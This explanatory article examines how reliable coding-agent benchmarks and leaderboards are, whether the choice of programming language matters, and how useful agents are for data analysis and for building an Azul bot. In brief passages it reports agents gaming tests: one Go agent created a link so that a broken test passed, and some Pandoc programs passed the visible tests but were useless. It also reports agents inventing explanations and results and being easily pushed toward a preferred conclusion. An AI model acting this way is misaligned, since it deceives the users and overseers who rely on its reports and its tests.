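Raising the effort level didn't always improve results in Luu's benchmarks. As he raised it, GPT-5.6 Luna got steadily worse on the first bzip2 task and generally worse on the second, but steadily better on Lost Cities.

If five effort levels were equally good, their results would fall in perfectly descending order by chance only once in 120 times, so Luna's decline is hard to dismiss as luck. But Luu tested several models on three tasks, which gave him many opportunities to see such a pattern.

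GPT-5.6 Sol did worse at max than at xhigh on the first bzip2 task and Lost Cities. Ultra did better than max on all three tasks and cost less on those two. Some programmers consider ultra a feature of the harness more than of the model, which may be why it doesn't behave like the next step up from max. With the older GPT-5.5, medium did better than high on Lost Cities and cost less.

Luu doesn't explain why this happens. On the bzip2 tasks, an agent with more time may make more changes, some of which slow the code down. Writing a game player from scratch leaves more room for extra work to help.

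In August, Luu used the Zstd decoder task to compare a single ultra run with medium-effort agents that he repeatedly asked to continue. Ultra did better for its cost, even though the medium agents had the advantage of stopping as soon as their program passed the hidden tests. Luu thinks repeated medium runs can get stuck because the agent keeps working from a bad first attempt. The comparison covered only one task, and beforehand he had given ultra only a 50% chance of winning.

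Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google found a similarly uneven benefit from extra reasoning in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

### One success and four in a row

Kelly and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how reliably models answer, so they arranged their questions in groups of four closely related ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently within a group.

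Random errors would explain much of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors at random, will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ of the time, or 88.5%. If it instead failed the same 3% of questions every time, repeating them wouldn't lower its score. The top models also got at least one success in four tries in every group, so they could do nearly all of these tasks but didn't do them every time.

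These are short questions. An agent's run has many more places to go wrong and costs more to repeat. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on how researchers test models, points out that measuring the best ones now means running tasks that take experts hours, "many times over". Using a model to grade the results can add more noise. When Luu had a model regrade finished work from a public benchmark, its verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time.

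This variation can be useful to someone who just wants a good result. Luu suggests running an agent several times and keeping the best attempt, if the tokens are affordable. On his first bzip2 task, where the standard deviation was 0.075, the better of two runs should beat the average run by about 0.04, and the best of four by about 0.08. Those gains are two and four times the improvement he measured from caveman mode, but they cost two and four times as much as a single run. They also depend on having a reliable way to tell which attempt is best, which is much easier for speed than for most other qualities of a program.

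## Choosing a model or a programming language from published scores

Few people can run every new model dozens of times on their own work, so many look at *leaderboards*, published rankings with one benchmark score per model. Luu finds these scores "basically meaningless" for choosing which model he should use.

When GPT-5.5 came out, Luu read different posts claiming that it was better, worse, cheaper and more expensive than GPT-5.4. His three small benchmarks support all of these claims. On the first bzip2 task, GPT-5.4 got better results for much less money. On Lost Cities, GPT-5.5 at high effort cost about as much as GPT-5.4 at xhigh and produced a better player. Which model had the better overall average could depend on whether he had happened to add another speed task or another game.

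Luu says a single score would help him only if the benchmark had the same mix of tasks as his own work and he had to use one model for everything.

### How three tasks can reverse a ranking

According to Luu, the best models pass most tasks in a public benchmark every time or fail them every time, so a small group of tasks in between decides the ranking. Suppose models A and B attempt 100 tasks. Both pass 50 and both fail 35, so only the other 15 can separate them. If the benchmark's author replaces three tasks that only A passes with three that only B passes, the ranking reverses:

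| | Original tasks | After replacing three |
|---|---|---|
| Both models pass | 50 | 50 |
| Both models fail | 35 | 35 |
| Only A passes | 10 | 7 |
| Only B passes | 5 | 8 |
| A's score | 60% | 57% |
| B's score | 55% | 58% |

Each replacement changes the gap by two points, because A loses a point and B gains one. This can happen without cheating, since an author who likes databases may pick different tasks from one who likes web pages. A's original lead was also weak evidence. If each of the 15 deciding tasks were a coin flip, one model or the other would win at least ten about 30% of the time.

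Luu compares this to the Tour de France, which used to have much longer time trials. They suited Miguel Indurain, who became a household name. Luu thinks that if the race had been slightly different, only cycling fans would have heard of him.

The number of runs also limits how precise a score can be. A model that passes a task half the time has only a 37.5% chance of passing exactly two of four runs. Otherwise, its measured pass rate will be off by 25 or 50 percentage points. These errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but they matter when only a few tasks separate two models.

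### DeepSWE

In August 2026, Luu examined two benchmarks that people kept citing to him. One was DeepSWE, which the startup Datacurve released in May. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes it as 113 tasks that Datacurve wrote from scratch for 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Because the tasks are new, models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. A hand-written program checks how each solution behaves, and each model attempts all the tasks four times.

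GPT-5.5 scored 70% at launch, sixteen points ahead of its nearest competitor, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. The leading companies' models had similar scores on an older leaderboard.

Luu complains that people quote such results as if a one-point difference meant something. On DeepSWE, one point is four or five successes in 452 attempts. But Datacurve published error margins. Its June 20 leaderboard, which theanonymousone (2026) shared as *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, listed Fable 5 at 70% ± 4 and GPT-5.5 at 67% ± 6, so readers could see that their order was uncertain.

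Those margins cover the variation between runs, not the choice of tasks. Treating the 113 tasks as a random sample of a larger collection could widen the margin on a score of 67% to as much as 9 points either way.

Luu then compared GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, both at xhigh, which scored 67% and 54%. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks and Opus on 22, and they tied on 34. The two models therefore differed on 79 of the 113 tasks, which fits poorly with his claim that a small group of tasks decides the ranking. Some of those differences are probably noise, such as four passes against three. But noise should favor each model about equally, and if it were the only cause, a split as uneven as 57 to 22 would occur less than once in 5,000 times.

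In the July essay, he also wrote that changing "a few tasks" could put Opus ahead. A 13-point gap is about 15 tasks, so it would take at least seven or eight replacements. Each would have to replace a task that GPT-5.5 passed in all four runs and Opus passed in none with one that had the opposite result. According to Datacurve's notice, which aesincs (2026) shared as *DeepSWE v1.1*, the order also stayed much the same when Datacurve removed unreliable tests and changed how it ran and scored the agents.

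Luu's stronger objection is that although GPT-5.5 really was better than Opus 4.8 at DeepSWE's tasks, he doesn't do that kind of work. Only four of the 79 tasks that separate the models are in Rust, a language he often uses agents for, and only one of those four vaguely resembles anything he had done in the past year. In the benchmark's other languages, he either doesn't use agents or uses them only for work so easy that any model can do it.

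### Senior SWE-Bench

Luu also looked at Senior SWE-Bench, which Snorkel AI (2026) released in July with researchers at Princeton University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Most of its 100 tasks come from real changes to 12 open-source projects, and half of the tasks are public. The instructions resemble a chat message from a colleague. They describe what is going wrong but give few technical details.

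On the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a "basic" solve is a solution that works. A "tasteful" solve, the kind used for the headline ranking, must also meet standards for length, code quality and consistency with the rest of the project.

A solution fails the length standard if it has at least twice as many lines as the expert's. On one task the expert's solution had 61 lines, and GLM-5.2 passed with 121. One more line would have made it a failure. Luu would prefer a gradual score, such as

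2*R* / (*R* + *N*)

where *R* is the number of lines in the expert's solution and *N* the number in the model's. With this formula, 121 lines would score 0.670 and 122 lines 0.667. He admits that any such formula is arbitrary, but so is a cutoff, and a cutoff turns a tiny difference into a pass or a fail.

The rule is strictest for tiny fixes. On one task, the expert changed a single line, which counts as one line deleted and one added, so a tasteful solution can add and delete at most three lines in total. Opus 4.7 wrote what looks to Luu like equivalent code, but it failed because it spread the new code over four lines for readability.

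Models also judge the quality of the code, and Luu had already found that these verdicts change when the same model grades the same work again. Switching the grader from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.6 Sol made an even bigger difference, cutting the number of solutions rated tasteful by more than half for both models he checked. He doesn't know which grader is more accurate.

Someone at Luu's workplace who thought Anthropic was far ahead cited the ranking at the time, which had Fable 5 first, Opus 4.8 second and GPT-5.6 Sol third. A preview that someone shared in another chat group showed scores of 25.0% and 24.4%, a difference of less than one task in 100. The headline results also used max effort for Anthropic's models and xhigh for OpenAI's.

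By late November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Opus 4.8 on Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, with 34.7% against 30.5%. Fable 5 had also risen to 34.7%, from the 29.1% given in an earlier article on the benchmark. The models were the same, so Snorkel AI had probably changed the tests or the grading. It now averages the verdicts of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whereas Luu's agent had told him that Sonnet 4.6 did the grading. The new order isn't much more trustworthy than the old one, because with about 100 tasks and one run of each, a four-point gap could easily be chance.

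### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

Senior SWE-Bench does address a real problem, because maintainers can have good reasons to reject working code. In March 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often this happens. The study used SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of 500 reported problems in 12 Python projects, which scores solutions by running tests.

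METR asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them where the changes came from. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates averaged 24 points below their benchmark scores. METR concludes that maintainers wouldn't have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, others broke unrelated code, and others didn't solve the reported problem. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, which someone comparing only test results wouldn't notice.

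The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can usually revise a rejected change. METR says better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the one-half figure may be out of date.

Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and estimates that 5–10% of its tasks contain errors. That error rate is larger than many of the score gaps people use to rank models.

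### The effect of the test setup

Epoch AI's scores on SWE-bench Verified also rose significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded its harness and test environments and changed its token limits. Comparing one model's score from January with another's from March would have meant comparing the setups too.

The setup made an even clearer difference on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In another post, he gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup. Fable therefore leads by about 9 points when both models use the standard setup, but the adapted setup raised Astra's score by about 30.

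DeepSWE and Senior SWE-Bench use the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, for every model on their own leaderboards. This makes the models easier to compare, but many programmers use Codex or Claude Code, where the results may differ. In his own experiments, Luu runs each model in the harness an ordinary user of it would have. Other sites mix results from different setups. On LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, the top score in autumn 2026 was 79.0, which Meta reported for its model Muse Wonder Full. The site doesn't record which harness Meta used.

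### Two results Luu can't explain

A benchmark's results can differ from a user's experience even when it seems to measure exactly what the user cares about. Luu has often given Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same real problem, and he finds that Opus 4.8 invents bad explanations much more often. Even some people who prefer Claude agree with him.

Luu has seen two benchmarks of how well models avoid making things up or detect false information, and Opus did much better than GPT on both. On one, Opus 4.8 came first and detected false information 95% of the time, including in questions about software. The GPT models ranked below Qwen, Grok, Kimi and several others.

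Luu suspects that the benchmarks measure something different, though he also considers that he and his friends may have been unlucky or may be using Opus badly. His suspicion is plausible, because rejecting a false statement in a question is a different task from finding the cause of a bug. A model could be good at detecting that a user has named a function that doesn't exist, and still invent a cause when it can't work out why a page won't load. A better test would use bugs with known causes and count how often each model confidently gives a wrong one. Luu hasn't run the experiments he would need, which he says are fairly expensive.

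The other mismatch involves games. Opus did substantially better than GPT on Luu's small Lost Cities benchmark, which gives an agent a single prompt and costs around $10 per run at xhigh. When he oversaw a longer project to build a game player stronger than any human, GPT seemed to do better. Neither model was useful without supervision, but GPT needed less prodding to stay on task, while Opus kept justifying nonsense.

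A single-prompt benchmark measures how far a model gets without help, but on a supervised project it matters more how easily a person can correct the model and whether it stays corrected. Luu says public benchmarks have moved towards imitating a naive user, while a professional who knows a model's usual mistakes will work around them. His evidence is informal, though, and he knew which model he was using when he judged it.

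### What scores can tell a user

Most people whose judgment Luu trusts evaluate models using their own and other people's impressions. Em Chu told him that online sentiment "at least won't be misleadingly precise". But impressions can mislead in the same way that one lucky run with a prompt trick can. Luu relies on impressions to judge the benchmarks too, since part of his case against the two leaderboards is that their rankings don't match what he and his friends have experienced.

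He also points out that Anthropic's business grew much faster than OpenAI's, even though GPT-5.5 beat the Opus models on most of these benchmarks. OpenAI gave free tokens to companies, including Luu's employer, where most people kept using Claude. This is decent evidence that leaderboards don't determine what people buy, but weak evidence about which model is better, because companies also choose products out of habit or for features unrelated to the model.

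Max Bittker agrees that noise confuses the public discussion. But he says many benchmark results have made him more confident that Opus models recover from confusing situations much better than Sonnet models, and that Chinese models "score well on SWE-Bench but underperform on novel tasks". According to Luu, Bittker seems to know every public benchmark and can predict what users will think of a model a couple of weeks after its release.

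Large gaps in scores can also be meaningful despite many of the problems above. Luu makes an exception for models with very different capabilities, and on DeepSWE a small change in the tasks couldn't have moved a model from 20% to 70%.

There is also some evidence that one ability number can summarize much of an entry's performance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* describes a statistical model with one ability number for each of 68 entries, one difficulty number for each task, and an adjustment for test conditions. The paper fits the model to 80% of about 36,000 results and uses it to predict the rest. For a random success and a random failure from those remaining results, the model gives the success a higher probability about 84.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy could come from the task difficulty numbers, and the 68 entries probably include weak models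 that are easy to tell apart from strong ones. The analysis also can't show whether the same ability numbers would predict results on Luu's work.

Sometimes a benchmark makes models look more alike than they are. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on four deliberately strange programming languages, including one whose programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Agents within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified were up to 88 points apart on these tasks. The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the code instead of writing it directly in the strange language.

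### Whether the programming language matters

People also use published scores to choose a programming language for their agents. One popular claim is that dynamically typed languages generally use fewer tokens than statically typed ones. A *statically typed* language, such as Rust or Java, checks types (the kinds of value a program handles, such as numbers and text) before the program runs, and programmers often have to write them out. A *dynamically typed* language, such as Python or Clojure, checks them while the program runs, so its code is usually shorter. Luu found the claim about tokens in Google's AI summary when he searched for information on the subject.

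The summary cited a blog post by Alderson, who counted the tokens in Rosetta Code solutions to the same small tasks in 19 languages. C needed 2.6 times as many tokens as Clojure. J, which Alderson added later, averaged 70 tokens to Clojure's 109. Alderson suggests that shorter code would let an agent work longer before filling its context window, but warns that the comparison isn't a scientific study.

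The test used solutions that people had posted rather than having agents write code, so the count leaves out what an agent reads, tries and repairs before it has a working program. That work accounts for most of the cost of a long task.

Another comparison that people cite, by a programmer named Endoh, did use agents. Only Rust and Haskell had failures in its 600 runs, and Endoh suggested that difficult languages might give AI more trouble. Luu found that one test looked for the agent's program in the wrong place, where no file existed. The first agent to use Go got around this by creating a link there to its own program. After that, the test ran the Go program regardless of which language was being tested, so every language passed it. Rust had failed only because its runs came before Go's, and it got a perfect score when Luu tested the actual Rust programs.

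In August 2026, Luu ran his own experiment, having GPT-5.6 Sol do two much larger tasks in many programming languages, at medium and ultra effort. In the first, agents wrote a Zstd decoder from the specification. In the second, they wrote a version of Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, with a large set of tests to work from. Luu scored both tasks with hidden tests.

The hidden tests were important for Pandoc because several agents passed all the visible tests with code that was useless for anything else. When Luu told agents that hidden tests existed, they did worse on the visible tests but substantially better on the hidden ones.

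At medium effort on Zstd, the mainstream dynamic languages were generally cheaper and more accurate, as Alderson's post would suggest. At ultra effort, results were mixed, and a couple of static languages did best. On Pandoc, whether a language was static or dynamic made no clear difference. Luu had been 95% confident that the general claim for dynamic languages would fail, and 98% confident that the claimed advantage of unusual languages like J would too. He counts both predictions as correct. He had also given a 60% chance that static languages would do somewhat better at ultra effort, which he counts as wrong.

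Programs in more popular languages tended to be cheaper and more accurate on both tasks. Luu thinks AI companies probably create less training material for obscure languages. PHP didn't do worse despite the amount of bad PHP code, and Haskell didn't do better despite its reputation as a powerful language.

The details of the failures are a good reason not to conclude much from any one language's score. Clojure did badly on Zstd mostly because of one mistake. A byte can hold a number from 0 to 255, but the conversion that agents chose stops with an error for anything above 127. That is half of all byte values, so a test with ten random bytes would miss the mistake only about once in a thousand times. The mistake caused test failures in 36 of 40 programs at medium effort and 5 of 40 at ultra. Clojure did much better on Pandoc, where this mistake mattered less.

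Luu found a new problem with how the agents had set up this experiment nearly every minute he looked. Agents that were supposed to work in assembly, for example, had originally written their programs in C and used a compiler to translate them. By his count, he fixed more than 100 such problems. He also tried a third task, a board game with confusing rules, but agents scored about zero in every language, so he couldn't use it to compare the languages.

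Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, tested five models on 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. Accuracy hardly depended on the language, except that one small model, Gemma, did much worse in OCaml. But the models used 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python on the same problems. For Java and Rust, the increase over Python depended on the model.

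Wu and colleagues also tested every intermediate version of the open models' programs to find out how the models used their tokens. In OCaml, 92% of Gemma's failed attempts didn't compile, so Gemma had more trouble with the language than with the problem. Another model, Qwen, typically needed one step to reach a correct solution in Python and six in OCaml. This is good evidence against choosing a language by the length of its finished programs.

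Luu dismisses this study because the problems are tiny and the agents could see all the tests. Those conditions limit how far the results apply, but the results fit his own finding about popular languages. The researchers estimate that a large public collection of code contains about 200 GB of Python, 12 GB of Rust and even less OCaml.

Differences between languages may be small on longer tasks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. One of its researchers wrote in an online discussion of Luu's results that six languages had similar success rates over 19 tasks. Tasks in Ada, which is much rarer than the others, took only about 25% more tokens than average. In Vals AI's results for newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored between 67.7% and 71.5% in all five languages tested, but Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.6% in Java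 and 55.6% in Rust. Someone who has already chosen a model may therefore want to check its results in the programming language they use.

These scores also leave out the cost of fixing memory errors. C and C++ programs can read or write memory they shouldn't, which Rust mostly prevents. A quick check after the Pandoc experiment found such errors in every C program and all but one of the C++ programs. Luu estimates that fixing them would have made both languages much more expensive than Rust.

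## Directing agents in data analysis and open-ended projects

A program that passes all its tests can still be improved. It could run faster or, if it plays a game, win more often. Someone who lets agents work on such a problem needs a way to measure progress, and Luu finds agents bad at measuring it. He thinks one reason is that they are very bad at understanding data.

Luu has read quite a few data analyses that agents did for other people, and has had agents do a fair number for him. He found every one that an agent did without much guidance "completely bogus". An agent would infer something deep from two numbers that had little to do with each other, or build a theory on a couple of examples when the rest of the data contradicted it. Some made attractive plots of something meaningless.

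While Luu was writing the essay, he glanced at an analysis of a system's resource use by Opus 4.8 at max effort, which put one task's share at 514%. Luu says nothing in this case could have exceeded 100%, though some monitoring tools show higher figures for a program that runs on several processor cores. One of his colleagues sometimes responds to such analyses with innocuous questions, such as what a term means, and usually gets either no answer or one that looks AI-written and is just as wrong.

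Yet when Luu began using agents for his own analyses, in about November 2025, work that would have taken weeks took hours.

### How often agents get data questions right

Luu doesn't say how many analyses he has seen, and his colleagues may have asked unusually hard questions. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents more systematically, with 104 questions about 17 datasets. Each question requires at least two databases, and the data is messy in ways that are common at companies. For example, two tables may format the same book's ID differently. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered only 57% of the questions correctly on the first try.

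When agents got a question wrong, they had usually found the right data but misused it. Nearly nine in ten wrong answers came from a bad plan or faulty code. One plan rated a decade's books by averaging the books' average ratings, which gives a book with one review as much weight as a book with a thousand. One program searched patient records for "MALE" and also matched "FEMALE". Mistakes like these don't produce an impossible number like 514%, so someone who reads only the answer probably won't notice them.

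A score of 57% is much better than what Luu saw, but Ma and colleagues left out questions without a single stable answer, such as "why are my sales going down?" Luu finds agents weakest on open-ended questions like that. Models also generally did worse on the questions from his exercises in benchmarking than he would expect of a reasonable junior colleague, unless he worded a question specifically so that a model could answer it.

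The newest models need less of this help with procedure, but they still have trouble deciding what the results mean. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 56 brain-imaging tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.994 out of 1 with instructions on which tools and settings to use, and 0.949 without them. In a separate test, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra judged whether patient data supported, contradicted or couldn't settle 36 claims from Alzheimer's studies, with three judgments per claim. In every run, the agents' code reproduced the numbers they had reported, but each model agreed with the experts' conclusion in only 79 of 108 judgments (73%). Without any data, Opus agreed 59% of the time and GPT 41%.

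Most of Opus's mistakes were overconfident. One association appeared in only 68% of 2,000 repetitions of an analysis, each with a different random selection of the participants. The experts therefore considered the claim unsettled, but Opus called it supported all three times. In one run, it pointed to the 94% of its alternative analyses that had found a significant result. Those analyses all used the same participants, so they couldn't show whether the result depended on who happened to be in the study. GPT more often made the opposite mistake and refused to draw a conclusion that the data supported.

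Even when each conclusion has a 73% chance of being right, nearly every full analysis may contain an error. If an analysis reaches ten independent conclusions, for example, all ten will be right only about 4% of the time. An early mistake can also spoil later steps, and *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, a 2026 survey of data-analysis agents, notes that it may become apparent only several steps later.

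Competent analyses can also reach different conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four older models, and an AI auditor rejected a third of them for problems such as made-up results. That rate overstates how often ordinary use would fail, because the researchers had told some agents to look for support for the hypothesis. With neutral instructions, the auditor rejected only 5% of the analyses by the best of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. But on one dataset, some of the analyses that passed the audit found a positive effect and others found a negative one.

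In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) traced such disagreements to particular choices in the analysis. They gave 150 agents ten years of trading data for a large US stock fund. When the agents assessed how trading volume had changed, 95% of the variation in their answers came from whether they measured it in dollars or shares. Both measures are reasonable, but a manager who reads only one agent's report may never learn that there was a choice. Reviews by other AI agents barely narrowed the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports narrowed it a lot, but mostly because the agents copied them.

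### Letting an agent finish a wrong analysis

The method that saves Luu the most time is to have one or more agents work in a loop until they produce a full analysis, which he expects to be wrong. He then corrects the parts he needs and lets the agents continue. Every time he looked at a part he hadn't yet corrected, it was wrong, and some parts needed several corrections. He hesitates to describe the method because he already sees so many bad analyses.

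Luu thinks a traditional analysis of the last problem he tried the loop on would have taken about two days. Steering an agent while doing other work would have taken one to three hours of his time, over a day or two. The loop took about five minutes of his time, over a few days. The first two figures are guesses, since he didn't use either of those methods on this problem. The loop saved his attention, but it may have taken longer from start to finish than doing the analysis by hand.

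An agent's wrong analysis can still be useful because much of the labor is in finding the data, writing queries, combining tables and drawing plots. Someone who knows the system can see that 514% is impossible and tell the agent to look for double counting. Giving that instruction takes far less time than writing the whole analysis from scratch.

The method depends on having someone who can recognize a wrong result, but that person may stop correcting an analysis once it matches what they already believed. Agents are easy to push toward a preferred conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposing beliefs often reported opposite conclusions from the same data. Bertran and colleagues found that describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points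 higher among agents encouraged to hunt for a favorable result than among those told it was implausible. A user who objects only to unwelcome results unintentionally gives a similar instruction.

### How many users each support ticket represents

Luu guarded against this in another analysis by writing down his guess before he saw the result. He had long wondered how many users run into a bug for each one who contacts support. To find out, he had agents list major incidents in which a site or feature failed for everyone who tried to use it, so the number of affected users was the number who had tried. The agents then found the support tickets that seemed to belong to each incident. If 10,000 users had tried and 50 tickets matched, the ratio would be 200 to 1.

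That ratio turned out to be typical, and many incidents had ratios between 100 and 1,000 to 1. Luu had guessed that range but leaned towards 1,000, so he was somewhat off. He thinks he spent about 15 minutes on the work. He estimates that it would otherwise have taken a couple of days, because he didn't know all the systems involved.

Luu checked the matching by comparing the agents' tickets with those that employees had tagged by hand, and the agents had found many more. He also read a handful of the matched tickets at random, and they seemed reasonable. Neither check rules out tickets that both the agents and the employees missed. A measured ratio of 200 should be 100 if the agents found only half of the relevant tickets, or 400 if half of their matches were wrong. Errors of that size hardly matter, because Luu only wanted the order of magnitude.

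He uses the result to answer people who say that "only six users were impacted" because a bug has six tickets attached. An agent might find 25 related tickets. Luu then supposes a ratio of 10,000 to 1 for a less severe bug, and concludes that at least 5,000 users were almost certainly affected and that 25,000 is plausible to likely. These numbers don't match:

| Users per ticket | Users affected, with 25 tickets |
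|---|---|
| 200 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 250,000 |

His totals fit ratios of 200 and 1,000. He may have written an extra zero or been deliberately cautious about the total. His objection to "only six users" holds with any of these ratios, but someone who used his example to judge a bug's urgency could be off by a factor of ten.

The higher ratios for less severe bugs are also guesses. Luu sensibly expects people to report minor problems less often, but he measured only major incidents. He started with complete failures because nobody knows how many users ran into a minor bug.

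### A superhuman Azul bot

Luu's most detailed example of a long project is a bot that plays the board game Azul. Players draft colored tiles and place them in rows on their boards to score points, with a bonus for completing a column. Language models weren't very good at playing it themselves. The January 2026 blog post *Azul and LLMs* reported that a fairly simple search program still beat every model its author tried. Luu instead had agents write a program that would learn to play.

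He started with GPT-5.1 or 5.2, knowing nothing about such programs. He now thinks every direction GPT suggested was bad, and most of the tutorials he found weren't much use either. Even so, training on a laptop, he had a superhuman bot after about five hours of his own time and a much stronger one after about 20.

The Azul world champion told Luu that "the bot is quite insane now" and seemed stronger than the champion. The champion said they had "no chance" with limited time and would need to play without a time limit to test this properly. The champion also enjoyed learning from the bot's creative moves, and had gone months without playing Azul on the main online platform.

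This is good evidence that the later bot was extremely strong, since few people are better placed to judge. The claim that it was superhuman after five hours has less support, because Luu gives no match results for that version. He also believes it was well above any other Azul bot at the time. He found most of the others fairly bad, though one public bot was an exception. Another strong bot had won a season on the online platform, but the platform voided the win because using a bot is cheating.

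Luu credits his success to measuring what he actually cared about and to looking for the cause of a problem instead of patching the symptom.

### Measures that looked better than the bot

The bot combined a neural network with a search through possible moves, and it learned by playing against itself. One measure of such training is the *loss*, or how far the network's predictions are from the results it should predict. Luu found that a change could reduce the loss without winning the bot any more games against people or other bots. This can happen, for example, when the network gets better at predicting games that are already decided, which doesn't help it choose moves in close ones. Luu also found that a change could win the bot more games without reducing the loss.

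Wins against older versions of the bot were misleading too. Game players often use *Elo ratings*, in which a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. If ten new versions in a row each score 64% against the one before, their ratings add up to a gain of 1,000 points, which implies that the last version would score 99.7% against the first.

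But adding up ratings this way assumes that skill lies on a single scale. In rock-paper-scissors, a bot that always plays paper beats an older version that always plays rock, but loses to scissors. A bot that learns from its own games can get good at exploiting its own habits. Luu says it is easy to gain 1,000 or 2,000 points against old versions without getting any better against people or bots with a different style.

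In some games, researchers can avoid this problem because they know the right answers. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) compared self-taught programs' play in Connect Four and Chomp with perfect play, and they stress that strong play isn't necessarily perfect. Luu had neither a perfect strategy for Azul to compare against nor a superhuman bot to use as an opponent. He plotted whatever seemed relevant, looked at the plots, and changed things in a direction he hoped would help.

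He admits this wasn't rigorous. A better test would add or remove one idea at a time and retrain the bot from scratch, but that seemed to require too much computation for a laptop. His results therefore show that the project as a whole worked, but not how much each change contributed.

### Why the bot kept opening in column 2

At one point, Luu's bot almost always tried to start in column 2 of its board. He tried obvious fixes, such as adding randomness so the bot would explore other openings in its practice games. Of these, only directly lowering the value the bot gave to column 2 stopped the behavior. Luu didn't want to rely on that, because he had no good way to choose how much to lower it and the underlying problem would remain.

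This happened because column 2 really was the best column on average, so the bot's experience favored it. Even when the bot opened in another column, it tended to return to column 2. It therefore rarely saw what happened when a player started another column and kept building it, and more random openings didn't change that.

Luu's solution was to copy a game partway through, rearrange the columns in the copy, and have the bot continue from there. For example, if column 2 is nearly full late in the game, its tiles might be in column 4 in the copy. By playing on, the bot learns that completing a nearly full column 4 can win. It can then learn that a half-full column 4 is worth building up, because that leads to a position it has already learned is good. Over many games, the bot learns this for earlier and earlier positions, back to the opening.

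After this change, the bot started in a reasonable variety of columns and its play became more robust in general, which suggests the problem wasn't limited to the opening. Luu says a company like DeepMind could have paid for enough games for the bot to learn this without help.

Luu thinks a visible mistake in a complicated system is often a sign of others that nobody can see. Fixing only the visible one leaves the others in place and makes them harder to find. He saw this in another Azul bot, whose author had published their instructions to Claude. The bot made a move so bad that a beginner wouldn't make it. The author had Claude add fixes until the bot stopped making that move, but it kept making other bad moves with the same underlying cause. Luu thinks fixing only visible mistakes and using poor measures were the main reasons other people's bots were worse than his, even when those people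 had spent more time on them.

Luu later tried newer models on the project, but only Fable 5 became able to work effectively on its own, after he had corrected it 15 to 20 times. By then he had already built a strong bot and knew which ideas would fail. A beginner without that experience might not have known what to correct.

### CodeClash

Luu points to *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which agents showed the same weakness. The agents wrote programs that competed in six games, including poker and a tank battle. In each round, an agent could take up to 30 steps to edit its program before the programs played each other, and it got the logs before the next round. The agents had to decide for themselves what to improve, and they remembered nothing between rounds except what they had saved with their code.

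The eight models formed 28 pairs, and each pair played ten 15-round tournaments in each game, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, winning about 70% of its tournaments, though it was fourth at poker.

The researchers emphasize how badly models recovered from losing. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. A loss also suggests that the opponent is strong, which weakens the evidence that losing made the models play worse. Suppose losing has no effect on how a model plays, and it wins 95% of rounds in 68% of its tournaments and 20% of rounds in the others. It would still win 71% of rounds overall but only 29% of those after a loss.

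The agents' behavior between rounds is better evidence. Each model outside the Claude Sonnet family made edits unsupported by the logs or its own tests in at least 65% of rounds. Sonnet 4.5 did better, but in the game BattleSnake it gave unsupported reasons for its losses in 46% of rounds. Agents often explained a loss after reading only the first lines of the log, which didn't show the decisive moment. Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, GPT-5 in 50%, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about one in five. GPT-5 made these classifications, and the researchers checked it against human judgments of 100 agent transcripts.

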